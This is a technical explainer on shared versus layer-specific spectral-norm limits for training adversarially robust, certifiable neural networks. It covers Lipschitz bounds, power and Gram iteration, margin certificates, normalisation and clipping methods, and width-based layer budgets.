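# Shared and layer-specific spectral-norm limits in training adversarially robust networks

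## How layer norms bound a network's sensitivity

A neural network that classifies images passes each image through a chain of layers, produces a score for every class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A tiny, well-chosen change to the image can change that prediction. One family of defences limits how much each layer can magnify the difference between two inputs. The usual measure of this magnification is the spectral norm of the layer's weight matrix. Designers must choose whether to set the same limit for every layer, set different limits for different layers, or limit the network as a whole.

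### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named an input with such a change an "adversarial example". They used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that made a network choose a given wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise does much less harm. Noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable left about half of them correctly classified, whereas the optimiser's changes, roughly a sixteenth of the size, left none correctly classified.

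The standard defence is adversarial training. For each training image, an algorithm searches a small ball around the image for the perturbation that most raises the loss (the number that training tries to make small). Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that point. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that because the search is only approximate, training minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss, and nobody can say what a better search would have found. Limits on layer norms bound how much any perturbation of a given size can change the network's output, including perturbations that no attacker has yet looked for. Designers can combine these limits with adversarial training.

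### The Lipschitz constant and the spectral norm

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. Here ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. If L is 4, two images that lie 0.1 apart cannot have score vectors more than 0.4 apart.

A single linear layer maps x to Wx + b. For two inputs x and y, the bias b cancels in the difference between the outputs, leaving W(x − y). The largest possible ratio of ‖W(x − y)‖ to ‖x − y‖ is the largest singular value of W. This is called the spectral norm, written ‖W‖, and it is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector.

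The 2×2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. It stretches vectors in every other direction by a factor between 1 and 3. For instance, it sends (1, 0) to (2, 1), which is about 2.24 times as long. The matrix's spectral norm is its largest stretch factor, 3, although most inputs grow by less.

### From single layers to the whole network

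Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a whole network is NP-hard and impractical for networks of useful size, but bounding it layer by layer is easy. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, set out the argument for this bound in networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

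Start with two inputs a distance d apart. After multiplication by the first weight matrix they are at most ‖W₁‖·d apart. ReLU then acts on each coordinate separately, and since |max(0, a) − max(0, b)| is never more than |a − b|, no coordinate of the difference grows. The distance after the first layer is still at most ‖W₁‖·d. The second layer multiplies this by at most ‖W₂‖, and so on down the chain:

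Lip(f) ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖.

The product bound holds for any activation that is 1-Lipschitz, meaning its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The bound is often far above the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most.

Other components need their own factors. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) list Lipschitz constants for common activations, including 1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU. Twelve GELU layers would therefore more than quadruple the bound. A residual block adds its input to the output of the layers it skips, so its constant is at most 1 plus theirs. Dot-product attention, the core of transformer models, has no finite constant over all inputs, so the product bound does not cover it.

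Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by a learned factor, is the component that most easily undoes a limit on weights. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) observed in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that when a method limits only the weight matrices, the batch-normalisation layers cancel the limit by scaling the signal back up. Any limit on layer norms therefore has to include the scaling in these layers.

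*Parseval Networks* (2017) notes that a network's constant can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Ten layers of spectral norm 1.1 give a product of about 2.6, while ten layers of norm 2 give 1,024. A product that is small enough relative to the gap between the scores rules out adversarial examples, but a large product does not show that they exist, since the true constant may be much lower.

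### Estimating a spectral norm

Finding singular values exactly at every training step would take too much computation, so most methods estimate the largest one by power iteration. This method starts with a random vector u, then repeatedly multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, and rescales the result to length 1. Each round magnifies the part of u along the most-stretched direction more than the rest, so u gradually turns towards that direction and the length of Wu approaches the spectral norm. According to Luo and colleagues, the error shrinks at least as fast as (σ₂/σ₁)ᵀ after T rounds, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values. Convergence is slow when the two are close.

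A convolutional layer is also a linear map, but its full matrix is enormous. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to avoid writing the matrix out, which is to use the convolution in place of W and the transposed convolution in place of its transpose. Tsuzuku and colleagues get the same effect from automatic differentiation, which makes the method work for any linear layer.

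Reshaping the convolution's kernel into a small matrix and taking that matrix's norm takes less computation than finding the convolution's true norm. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that the true norm is never below the reshaped one and can exceed it by a factor that depends on the layer's geometry. A layer whose reshaped norm is within a cap can therefore have a true norm above it.

Training commonly uses one round of power iteration per weight update. The weights change little between updates, so the vector from the previous step is already a good starting point. Each estimate can be too low but never too high, because it measures how much the matrix stretches one particular vector, while the spectral norm is the maximum over all vectors. With the 2×2 matrix above and a start at (1, 0), the successive estimates are 2.236, 2.984 and 2.9998, and the true value is 3.

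The shortfall compounds across layers. If the estimate for each of ten layers is 5% too low, their product is 40% too low. That may be tolerable for steering training, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. Delattre and colleagues introduced an alternative, Gram iteration, that provides an upper bound. It repeatedly replaces the matrix with its transpose times itself, computes the Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm), and takes a root to undo the repeated squaring. For the same 2×2 matrix, it gives 3.162, 3.009 and 3.0001, approaching the true value from above. In their numerical comparison, it converged in fewer than 12 rounds, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000.

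### The margin certificate

The margin of an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Tsuzuku and colleagues showed how a margin and a Lipschitz constant together yield a guarantee. For a correctly classified input and a network with Lipschitz constant at most L, no perturbation of Euclidean length smaller than

margin / (√2 · L)

can change the prediction.

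A perturbation of length ε moves the vector of scores by at most L·ε. A movement of fixed length narrows the gap between two scores most when one falls and the other rises by equal amounts, which narrows the gap by √2 times that length. The margin therefore falls by at most √2·L·ε and stays positive as long as ε is below the stated radius.

Suppose the margin is 1 and L is 4. The radius is then 1/(1.414 × 4), or about 0.177. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, is usually tested with a Euclidean perturbation size of 36/255, or about 0.141, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The input passes because its radius is larger than the test size. It would still pass with L at 5, but with L at 6 the radius drops to 0.118 and the certificate fails. A perturbation of size 36/255 could change a single colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or every value in the image by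 about two thirds of a step.

The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to L. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles every score, the margin and L, so the radius stays the same. A large margin alone is therefore not evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, implying a Lipschitz constant above 100. A network built to have a constant of 1 had a margin of only about 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24.

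Any valid upper bound, including the product bound, can replace L, but a looser bound certifies a smaller radius. An underestimate makes the certified radius too large, so it may include perturbations that succeed. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary network for handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which does not change the network's actual sensitivity. A bug in an earlier certifier then produced a Lipschitz constant that was far too small, and the software reported 98.42% of test images as correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. Attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 images. The bug was unrelated to stopping power iteration early, but an underestimate from early stopping can produce a false guarantee in the same way.

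### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. A defender wants to know the true robust accuracy at a given ε, which is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under every perturbation up to that size. Researchers usually cannot compute this, so they bound it between two measurable quantities.

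Attacked accuracy is accuracy under the strongest attack tried, at a stated ε and norm. It is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a failed attack does not show that every attack would fail. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) makes this its main objection to defences that rest on testing alone, since later attacks may defeat models that look robust today. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and provably stably up to ε. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because the lack of a proof does not mean that an adversarial example exists. From lowest to highest, the order is certified, true robust, attacked and clean accuracy.

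The gap between the certified lower bound and the upper bound from attacks depends on the network. Tobler and colleagues trained a digit classifier with certification in mind and proved that 95.74% of its test predictions were stable at ε = 0.3. Several attacks combined gave an upper bound only 1.72 percentage points higher. These figures count stable predictions whether or not they are correct. On a larger network for photographs of house numbers, Tsuzuku and colleagues measured 86.90% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.2, but the median certified radius was only on the order of 0.029. The true robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 could therefore be almost anywhere below 86.90%. Their attack used no random restarts, so a stronger one might well have lowered that figure.

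The gap between clean and certified accuracy can also be wide. Tobler and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with 57.7% clean accuracy and 35.95% certified accuracy at ε = 0.141. A method that raises certified accuracy may make a network more robust, or may only make its robustness easier to prove.

### Three meanings of "a Lipschitz limit"

A shared cap limits every layer's spectral norm to the same value c, so the product bound for n layers is at most cⁿ. *MaxGain* (2018) describes a common way to enforce the cap, in which a projection step during training pulls each layer's constant back below a value the user chooses. A cap of 1 is by far the most common choice, according to Brau and colleagues, since the bound for the whole network is then 1 at any depth.

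With layer-specific limits, each layer i has its own maximum spectral norm cᵢ, which the designer can fix in advance or learn during training. The product bound is then at most c₁·c₂·…·cₙ.

A network target limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network but not how it is divided between layers. The training method of Tsuzuku and colleagues works at the network level. It adds √2·ε·L to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss, where L is the current bound on the entire network's Lipschitz constant and ε is the robustness the user wants. Training can respond by raising the margin or by lowering L, and it can lower L in whichever layer this does the least harm.

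Consider three networks of three layers each, with spectral norms (2, 2, 2), (1, 2, 4) and (8, 1, 1). The product of the norms is 8 in each network, so the product bound gives all three the same certified radius when their margins are equal. Only the first network satisfies a shared cap of 2 on every layer, and only the second satisfies layer-specific budgets of 1, 2 and 4, but all three meet a target of 8 on the product. Papers use "global threshold" for both the shared cap and the target on the product, although the same number can impose very different limits. In a ten-layer network, a cap of 2 on each layer allows a product as high as 1,024, far above a target of 2 on the product itself.

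## The case for one limit shared by every layer

A shared limit has only one setting, its value c. Trying three values of c on a 20-layer network takes three training runs. Trying every combination of three values per layer would take 3²⁰ runs, or about 3.5 billion, which is impractical. Some methods instead learn the limits during training, but they add their own settings.

The designer also knows the bound before training starts. With a shared limit of c, the Lipschitz constant of an n-layer network stays at or below cⁿ however the weights change. With c = 1, certifying a CIFAR-10 image at the usual perturbation size of 36/255 requires a margin of √2 × 0.141, or about 0.2, throughout training. In the network-level method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, the required margin changes whenever the current bound on the Lipschitz constant changes.

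A shared limit is simple to enforce because each layer can be checked on its own. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, reports that existing work bounds the whole network by bounding each layer independently. With a cap of 2, a layer whose norm has reached 2.5 must be reduced to 2, regardless of the other layers' norms. If the limit were instead 8 on the product of the norms, three layers with norms 2.5, 2 and 2 would exceed it with a product of 10, and another rule would be needed to choose which layer to shrink.

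A shared cap c also keeps any single layer's norm from growing without limit. Two layers with norms of 100 and 0.01 meet a target of 1 on the product, but the first exceeds any modest cap. Rescaling can produce such uneven norms without changing the function, so they don't necessarily make a network more sensitive. But they are awkward to handle numerically, and Tobler and colleagues used a network like this to fool a certifier. A shared cap would have ruled that network out once the norm of its growing layer passed c.

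A cap restricts only the largest of a layer's singular values, and the methods for enforcing it differ mainly in what they do to the others. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches a particular set of perpendicular input directions. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1.

### Projection after each update

Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, let training take an ordinary step and then correct any layer that has gone over the cap. With λ as the cap, the correction is

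W → W / max(1, ‖W‖/λ).

If ‖W‖ is at most λ, the divisor is 1 and W does not change. If ‖W‖ is larger, the division scales the whole matrix down so that its norm is exactly λ. With λ = 2, the example matrix shrinks by a third and its singular values go from 3 and 1 to 2 and 0.67, even though the smaller one was already within the limit.

After every weight update, the algorithm applies the same λ to each layer in turn, so the bound for a network of depth d is λᵈ. It treats batch normalisation as another layer, which multiplies each channel by a learned factor divided by the channel's standard deviation. The norm of this layer is the largest of these ratios, and the same formula caps it. Gouk and colleagues use a running average of the variance because the variance of a single batch is too noisy.

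The formula also works with other ways of measuring length. If distance means the largest change in any one coordinate, a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its weight matrix, which a program can compute exactly in one pass. The spectral norm has to be estimated by power iteration. The estimate can be too low, so a layer can pass the check even if it is slightly over the cap.

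### Spectral normalisation

Projection leaves a layer alone until it breaks the cap. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, instead divide every weight matrix by its own norm, at every step:

W → W / ‖W‖.

Every layer then has a norm of 1, and the bound for the network is also 1. Dividing a layer by its norm shrinks a layer with norm 3 to a third of its size and doubles a layer with norm 0.5. The smaller singular values keep their ratio to the largest, so singular values of 3 and 1 become 1 and 0.33.

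The method of giving every layer the same limit comes from image generation. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Training becomes unstable when the discriminator's output changes too steeply, so Miyato and colleagues normalised the discriminator's weights to limit that steepness. The method's only setting was the Lipschitz constant, which bounds how steeply the output can change, and they report that the method worked well without tuning it.

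Division by the spectral norm is part of the network's computation, so the weight updates take it into account. Miyato and colleagues showed that the resulting gradient is the ordinary gradient minus a term along the direction that the layer already stretches most, with a strength that depends on the data. This term discourages the layer from putting all its sensitivity into one direction.

A norm of roughly 1 is good enough for a discriminator. Miyato and colleagues measured layer norms between about 1 and 1.05 during training. But if twenty layers each had a norm of 1.05, the product of their norms would be 2.65, and a certificate that assumed a bound of 1 would overstate the radius by that factor.

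Convolutions can cause a larger error. Miyato and colleagues normalised the reshaped kernel, whose norm can be lower than that of the convolution itself. *Parseval Networks* shows how large the gap can be for one-dimensional convolutions. A kernel of width 3 uses each input value up to three times, so the convolution's norm can be up to √3 times that of the reshaped kernel. Over 20 layers, that factor could compound to 59,049. *Parseval Networks* corrects for this by dividing each convolution's output by the square root of the kernel width.

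### Orthogonal and Parseval layers

Dividing a layer's weights by their spectral norm limits stretching but not shrinking, which also compounds across layers. If every layer multiplies a particular difference between two inputs by 0.33, that difference almost vanishes after 20 layers. The network then responds to it far less than its bound of 1 allows. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) make this criticism of spectral normalisation in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, arguing that it can under-use a network's Lipschitz capacity.

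Their remedy is to set every singular value to 1. A square matrix of this kind is called orthogonal, and it rotates or reflects its input without changing any length. *Parseval Networks* describes an early method that comes close to this. After each ordinary update to a hidden layer, training applies a second one:

W → (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The update changes each singular value σ separately, replacing it with (1 + β)σ − βσ³. A value of 1 stays the same, a value between 0 and 1 rises, and a value somewhat above 1 falls. With β = 0.5, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999 over four updates. Brau and colleagues point out that the update with this β is the same as a step of a standard algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal.

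The Parseval experiments used a much smaller β, 0.0003 on CIFAR-10. At that value, one update moves a singular value of 0.5 only to 0.5001, but training involves tens of thousands of updates. In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, the final singular values were tightly clustered around 1, whereas ordinary training left them widely spread, with nearly as many small values as large ones. Some values in a cluster around 1 are above 1, so the method pushes the norm toward 1 but does not guarantee an upper bound.

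Later methods close that gap by building the constraint into the layer. Training adjusts unconstrained parameters, and a fixed formula turns them into a matrix whose norm is at most 1. The Cayley transform, for example, takes a matrix A whose transpose is −A and returns the orthogonal matrix (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. If A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the result is a rotation by 90 degrees, and replacing the 1 in both rows with another number changes only the angle.

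*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2023) examined seven constructions for convolutions. Four of them (BCOP, Cayley, SOC and LOT) aim to make layers orthogonal, while the other three (AOL, CPL and SLL) only keep the norm at or below 1. AOL, for instance, divides each column of the weight matrix by a number computed from the column's overlap with all the others, which guarantees a norm of at most 1 without power iteration. LipNeXt takes a third approach, changing the optimiser so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

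Anil and colleagues proved that the weight matrices of some networks can be replaced by ones whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function the network computes. The theorem applies to networks with one output whose layers all have norm at most 1 and whose output changes at the full rate of 1 at almost every input. It does not cover functions that are flatter in places.

Anil and colleagues also showed that if a network's layers have norm at most 1 and its activation is ReLU, the only functions it can represent with a slope of 1 almost everywhere are linear, so it cannot represent even the absolute value. ReLU loses the negative part of the signal, so they replaced it with GroupSort, which divides a layer's outputs into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting changes the order of the values but loses none of them. Prach and colleagues used MaxMin, the version with groups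 of two, in all their networks.

Miyato and colleagues, by contrast, argued against orthogonality because setting every singular value to 1 gives equal weight to every feature, including those that training would otherwise have discarded. When they widened the discriminator's last layers, image quality fell with a penalty that pushes layers towards orthogonality but held up with spectral normalisation. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, quality levelled off after about 20,000 training steps with the penalty but kept improving with spectral normalisation. These results concern generated images, so they are limited evidence about certified accuracy, where a signal that fades from layer to layer directly reduces the margin. They do show that forcing every singular value up to the cap harms performance in some tasks.

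### Spectral clipping

The least intrusive way to enforce a cap c on a layer's spectral norm is to replace each singular value σ with min(σ, c), which lowers the values above c and leaves the others alone. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, argue that dividing the whole matrix by a constant instead can make the layer behave very differently, and that this makes training less effective.

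With a cap of 2, clipping changes the example matrix's singular values from 3 and 1 to 2 and 1, while projection changes them to 2 and 0.67. Gouk and colleagues describe their projection as finding the closest matrix within the cap. This is true if distance is measured by the spectral norm, but clipping is then equally close, since both results are 1 away from the original. If distance is measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries, clipping is closer, at 1 compared with 1.05.

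The algorithm, FastClip, finds the direction that the matrix stretches most, subtracts just enough from the matrix to reduce that stretch to c, and then looks for the next direction stretched by more than c. It works without the full list of singular values. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that one such correction every 100 training steps was enough, although a layer can exceed c in between.

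Convolutions make exact clipping harder because their singular values can't all be chosen freely. A 1×1 kernel with one channel and a weight of 3 multiplies every pixel by 3, so all its singular values are 3, and lowering one lowers them all. For larger kernels with a single input channel and padding that wraps around the image, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues proved that all but at most two of the singular values come in equal pairs. Some earlier methods clipped the list of singular values and then looked for a kernel that had the clipped values, but such a kernel may not exist. FastClip instead adjusts the kernel itself in small steps. In a test on four kinds of convolution with a target of 1, only FastClip, of the methods compared, reached the target in all four.

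The table applies each method, with a cap of 1, to one layer that breaks the cap and one that does not.

| Method | Singular values 4, 0.8, 0.4 become | Singular values 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 become |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1, 0.2, 0.1 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| Orthogonal layers | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Spectral clipping | 1, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 |

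All four methods give the same bound for the whole network, but the networks trained with them can behave very differently. A poor result with one method is therefore weak evidence against shared limits in general.

### Why the cap is usually 1

In a deep network, a small change in the cap has a large effect on the bound. Over 20 layers, a cap of 1 gives a bound of 1, a cap of 1.1 gives about 6.7, and a cap of 2 gives 1,048,576. Certifying an image at 36/255 then requires margins of about 0.2, 1.3 and 209,000, respectively. A cap of 0.9 shrinks the bound to 0.12, which forces the scores for all images close together.

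The bound depends just as much on depth. Going from 20 layers to 40 raises it from 6.7 to 45 for a cap of 1.1, and from about a million to about a trillion for a cap of 2. A designer who adds layers therefore has to choose the cap again, unless it is 1. One way is to choose a bound for the whole network and take its nth root, where n is the number of layers. For a bound of 8 over 20 layers, the cap is about 1.11.

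If every layer's spectral norm is capped at 1, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. If the layers are also orthogonal and the activation only sorts its inputs, the gradient keeps its size as it passes back through the network, so it doesn't explode or vanish before reaching the early layers, as often happens in deep networks.

Skip connections need separate treatment. Even if every inner layer of a residual block has norm 1, the block's Lipschitz bound is 2, and the bound for 20 blocks is about a million. *Parseval Networks* replaces the block's sum with a weighted average, using learned nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so the bound for each block is 1. CPL and SLL keep the skip connection but choose the inner part so that the whole block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

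### Restoring the scale at the output or in the loss

The obvious objection is that one limit is unlikely to suit every layer. Miyato and colleagues themselves found some evidence for this, as their GANs improved when they gave each normalised layer its own trainable norm.

Defenders of a shared limit argue that capping every layer's spectral norm at 1 removes only the network's overall scale, which the designer can restore at a single point in the network. Anil and colleagues note that a method that can learn every 1-Lipschitz function can also produce every K-Lipschitz function by multiplying the output by K.

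Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, develop the argument for classifiers. Dividing the scores of any network with Lipschitz constant L by L gives a function with a constant of 1. Since all the scores shrink by the same factor, the highest stays the highest, and the prediction is the same for every input. Accuracy and the set of adversarial examples are therefore unchanged. As a demonstration, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels until it got 99.96% of the labels right, which it could do only by memorising them.

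If scale makes no difference to the predictions, it is not obvious why networks with a cap of 1 have a reputation for low accuracy. Béthune and colleagues put part of the blame on the loss. For two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss on an input with margin m is

log(1 + e^(−τm)),

where τ, the temperature, is normally left at 1. An ordinary network can make this loss as small as it likes by scaling up its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot. At a margin of 0.34, roughly that of the 1-Lipschitz network Brau and colleagues plotted, the loss is 0.54. A network with no idea which class is right would have a loss of 0.69. Training therefore keeps working to widen the margins of images that are already correct, at the expense of those that are still wrong. With τ = 10, the loss at the same margin is 0.03, and training can turn to the harder images.

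Multiplying the temperature τ by 10 has the same effect on the loss as multiplying the scores by 10, so tuning τ is equivalent to tuning L. A high τ favours accuracy over wide margins and robustness. Some papers instead define temperature as a number that divides the scores. Prach and colleagues, for example, divided by 0.25, which makes the scores four times as large. As *LiST* (2026) sets out, dividing the scores by T turns an L-Lipschitz network into an L/T-Lipschitz one.

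*Parseval Networks* uses an early form of this idea. It keeps the spectral norms of only the hidden layers near 1 and applies ordinary weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to the last layer. This weight decay then controls the scale of the whole network. A recent example is *LipSSD* (2026), an object detector with Lipschitz-constrained layers, which applies a temperature to the classification loss to trade accuracy against robustness.

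The reply assumes that a factor removed from a middle layer has the same effect when the designer puts it back at the end. *LipSSD* gives some reason to doubt this. On Pascal VOC, a demanding object-detection dataset of photographs, it also tested a version that multiplies each convolution's output by the square root of the ratio of its outgoing to its incoming connections. A layer with four times as many outgoing as incoming connections gets a factor of 2, so the scale differs from layer to layer. This version had a larger Lipschitz constant but performed better, even though the temperature could already adjust the scale at the end.

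## The case for different limits in different layers

The extra factor in *LipSSD* is the square root of the ratio of a layer's outgoing to incoming connections. It matches a rule that other researchers derived for a different purpose, to keep signals at a usable size as networks get wider. The rule gives a layer that widens the signal a larger limit than a layer that narrows it.

Layers differ in role as well as shape. The first takes in pixels, the last produces scores, and batch-normalisation layers in between rescale channels. A shared cap can greatly reduce one layer's norm and leave another's unchanged. Suppose ordinary training would give three layers norms of 0.8, 1.5 and 6. A shared cap of 2 has no effect on the first two layers but cuts the third to a third of its size, which lowers the product of the norms from 7.2 to 2.4. Separate limits of 0.5, 0.8 and 6 also give a product of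 2.4, but they shrink the first two layers and leave the third unchanged. In a plain ReLU network, rescaling the layers can turn one set of norms into the other without changing the network's output, so the case for separate limits is strongest where such rescaling is unavailable or where the choice of norms affects how well training goes.

### Budgets set by shape

A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, a shape common in transformers, has to double the length of its input vector to keep entries at about the same size. A vector with 768 entries of about 1 has length √768, or about 27.7, while one with 3,072 such entries has length √3,072, or about 55.4. A layer going from 3,072 back to 768 has to halve the length. A spectral norm of 1 in both layers would shrink the typical entry to half or less in the widening layer and could double it in the narrowing one.

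Measuring vectors by their root-mean-square (RMS) length removes this effect of width. The RMS length of a vector z with d entries is

‖z‖_RMS = ‖z‖ / √d,

which is the size of a typical entry. The RMS-to-RMS norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector when both lengths are RMS lengths. Pethick, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs*, give the conversion from the spectral norm:

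‖W‖_RMS→RMS = √(d_in / d_out) · ‖W‖.

A limit of 1 in this norm allows a spectral norm of up to √(d_out/d_in), which is 2 for the 768→3,072 layer and 0.5 for the 3,072→768 layer. Using the same limit in this norm for every layer can therefore give different layers different spectral-norm limits.

Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, arrive at the same scaling by asking what a very wide network needs in order to learn. They want the entries of every hidden layer to stay around order one, because activation functions work best on inputs of that size, and they want each training step to change those entries by a similar amount. Both hold if the spectral norms of the weights and of their updates scale as √(d_out/d_in).

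The spectral norm is the most a layer can stretch any input, so the argument also requires typical inputs to be stretched by nearly that much. For random Gaussian weights with standard deviation s, Yang and colleagues note that a layer stretches a given vector by about s√d_out, while its spectral norm is about s(√d_in + √d_out). A vector in the 768→3,072 layer is therefore stretched by about two thirds of the maximum. The same formulas give only a third for the 3,072→768 layer, and their claim covers only layers that do not narrow the signal. Weight updates align better with inputs, because a gradient step on a single example changes the weights exactly along that example's features. The update therefore stretches those features by its full spectral norm.

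This reasoning determines how norms should grow with width, but not the constants. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) writes the limit for a hidden layer as ρ√(p_ℓ/p_{ℓ−1}), where p_ℓ is the layer's output width, p_{ℓ−1} its input width and ρ a multiplier. If all the hidden layers have the same width, the ratio is 1 and they all share the limit ρ. Limits set by layer shape therefore differ from a shared cap only where the width changes.

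Pethick and colleagues treat the first and last layers differently from the rest. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the usual rule of √(d_out/d_in) would give a first layer with 256 outputs a limit of about 0.29. They use max(1, √(d_out/d_in)) instead, which raises the limit to 1. For the last layer, they recommend limiting the absolute value of each weight to 1/d_in, so that no score can exceed the average absolute value of the hidden entries.

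Their optimiser stays within the budgets without a projection step. Each update is a weighted average,

W → (1 − γ)W + γM,

where γ is a step size between 0 and 1 and M is a matrix that sits exactly at the layer's limit, chosen from recent gradients. An average of two matrices within a limit is also within it. On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the best step size stayed the same when they changed the width, so a designer could tune a narrow network and reuse the setting on a wide one. That is a benefit for training, and the experiment did not measure robustness.

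Certification depends on the product of the layers' budgets, and the hidden widths cancel out of that product. With layer widths of 3,072, 256, 256 and 10, the budgets under the plain rule multiply to √(10/3,072), or about 0.057. A limit of 1 per layer in the RMS-to-RMS norm therefore gives a Euclidean bound about 17.5 times smaller than a spectral-norm cap of 1 per layer does. Bounds reported in the two norms must be converted before they can be compared. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, report an RMS-to-RMS bound of 15.2 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which is a Euclidean bound of about 0.87 with 3,072 inputs and 10 scores.

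### Penalties that let the norms settle

A designer who does not know how much each layer should stretch its input can charge for large norms instead of forbidding them. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, train the network to minimise

loss + (λ/2) · (‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² + … + ‖Wₙ‖²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of a layer's term is σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, where σ₁ is the largest singular value, v₁ is the input direction that the layer stretches most, and u₁ is the output direction to which it sends v₁. Each step therefore shrinks only the largest singular value. If the learning rate times λ is 0.1, singular values of 3 and 1 become 2.7 and 1. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the squares of all the singular values, would turn them into 2.7 and 0.9.

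The pull on a layer is λ times its norm, and the norm stops falling when that pull equals the rate at which extra stretch would lower the loss. If λ is 0.01, the pull is 0.04 on a layer of norm 4 and 0.01 on a layer of norm 1. A layer can stay at norm 4 only if extra stretch there would lower the loss four times as fast as it would in the layer at norm 1.

Yoshida and Miyato compared this penalty with weight decay, adversarial training and no regularisation on four combinations of network and dataset, each with small and large training batches. Their penalty gave the highest test accuracy in six of the eight cases. On CIFAR-10 with large batches it reached 88.5%, against 87.0% for adversarial training and 86.3% for weight decay. Weight decay was most accurate in the other two cases, including a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with small batches (71.8% to 70.9%).

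None of these alternatives held the layers to equal norms, so the results don't show much about whether unequal norms helped. The norms may not even have differed much. One hint of this is that the DenseNet layer in the plot of singular values was picked arbitrarily, because all the weight matrices looked similar.

The sum of squares also tracks the product bound poorly as depth changes. With every norm at 2, going from 5 layers to 10 doubles the sum from 20 to 40 but raises the product from 32 to 1,024. In *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization*, Liu, Williams and colleagues (2022) found that the same penalty strength had different effects on networks of 5 and 10 layers, so a designer who adds layers has to retune it. Their method penalises the product instead.

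When layers have unequal norms, the sum-of-squares penalty falls most if the largest norm is lowered, while the product penalty falls most if the smallest is lowered. For example, in a three-layer network, the norms 4, 1 and 0.5 have a sum of squares of 17.25 and a product of 2. The table shows how much each penalty falls when one norm is lowered by 0.1 and the others stay fixed.

| Norm lowered by 0.1 | Fall in the sum of squares | Fall in the product |
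|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

Penalizing the sum of the layers' squared spectral norms mainly shrinks the largest norm, while penalizing their product mainly shrinks the smallest. Suppose three layers have norms of 4, 1 and 0.5. One gradient step of size 0.1 on half the sum of squares reduces them to 3.6, 0.9 and 0.45, which keeps their proportions. The same step on the product reduces them to 3.95, 0.8 and 0.1, which raises the ratio of largest to smallest from 8 to about 40. In real training, the loss would counteract this shrinkage, especially in a layer whose norm had fallen so far.

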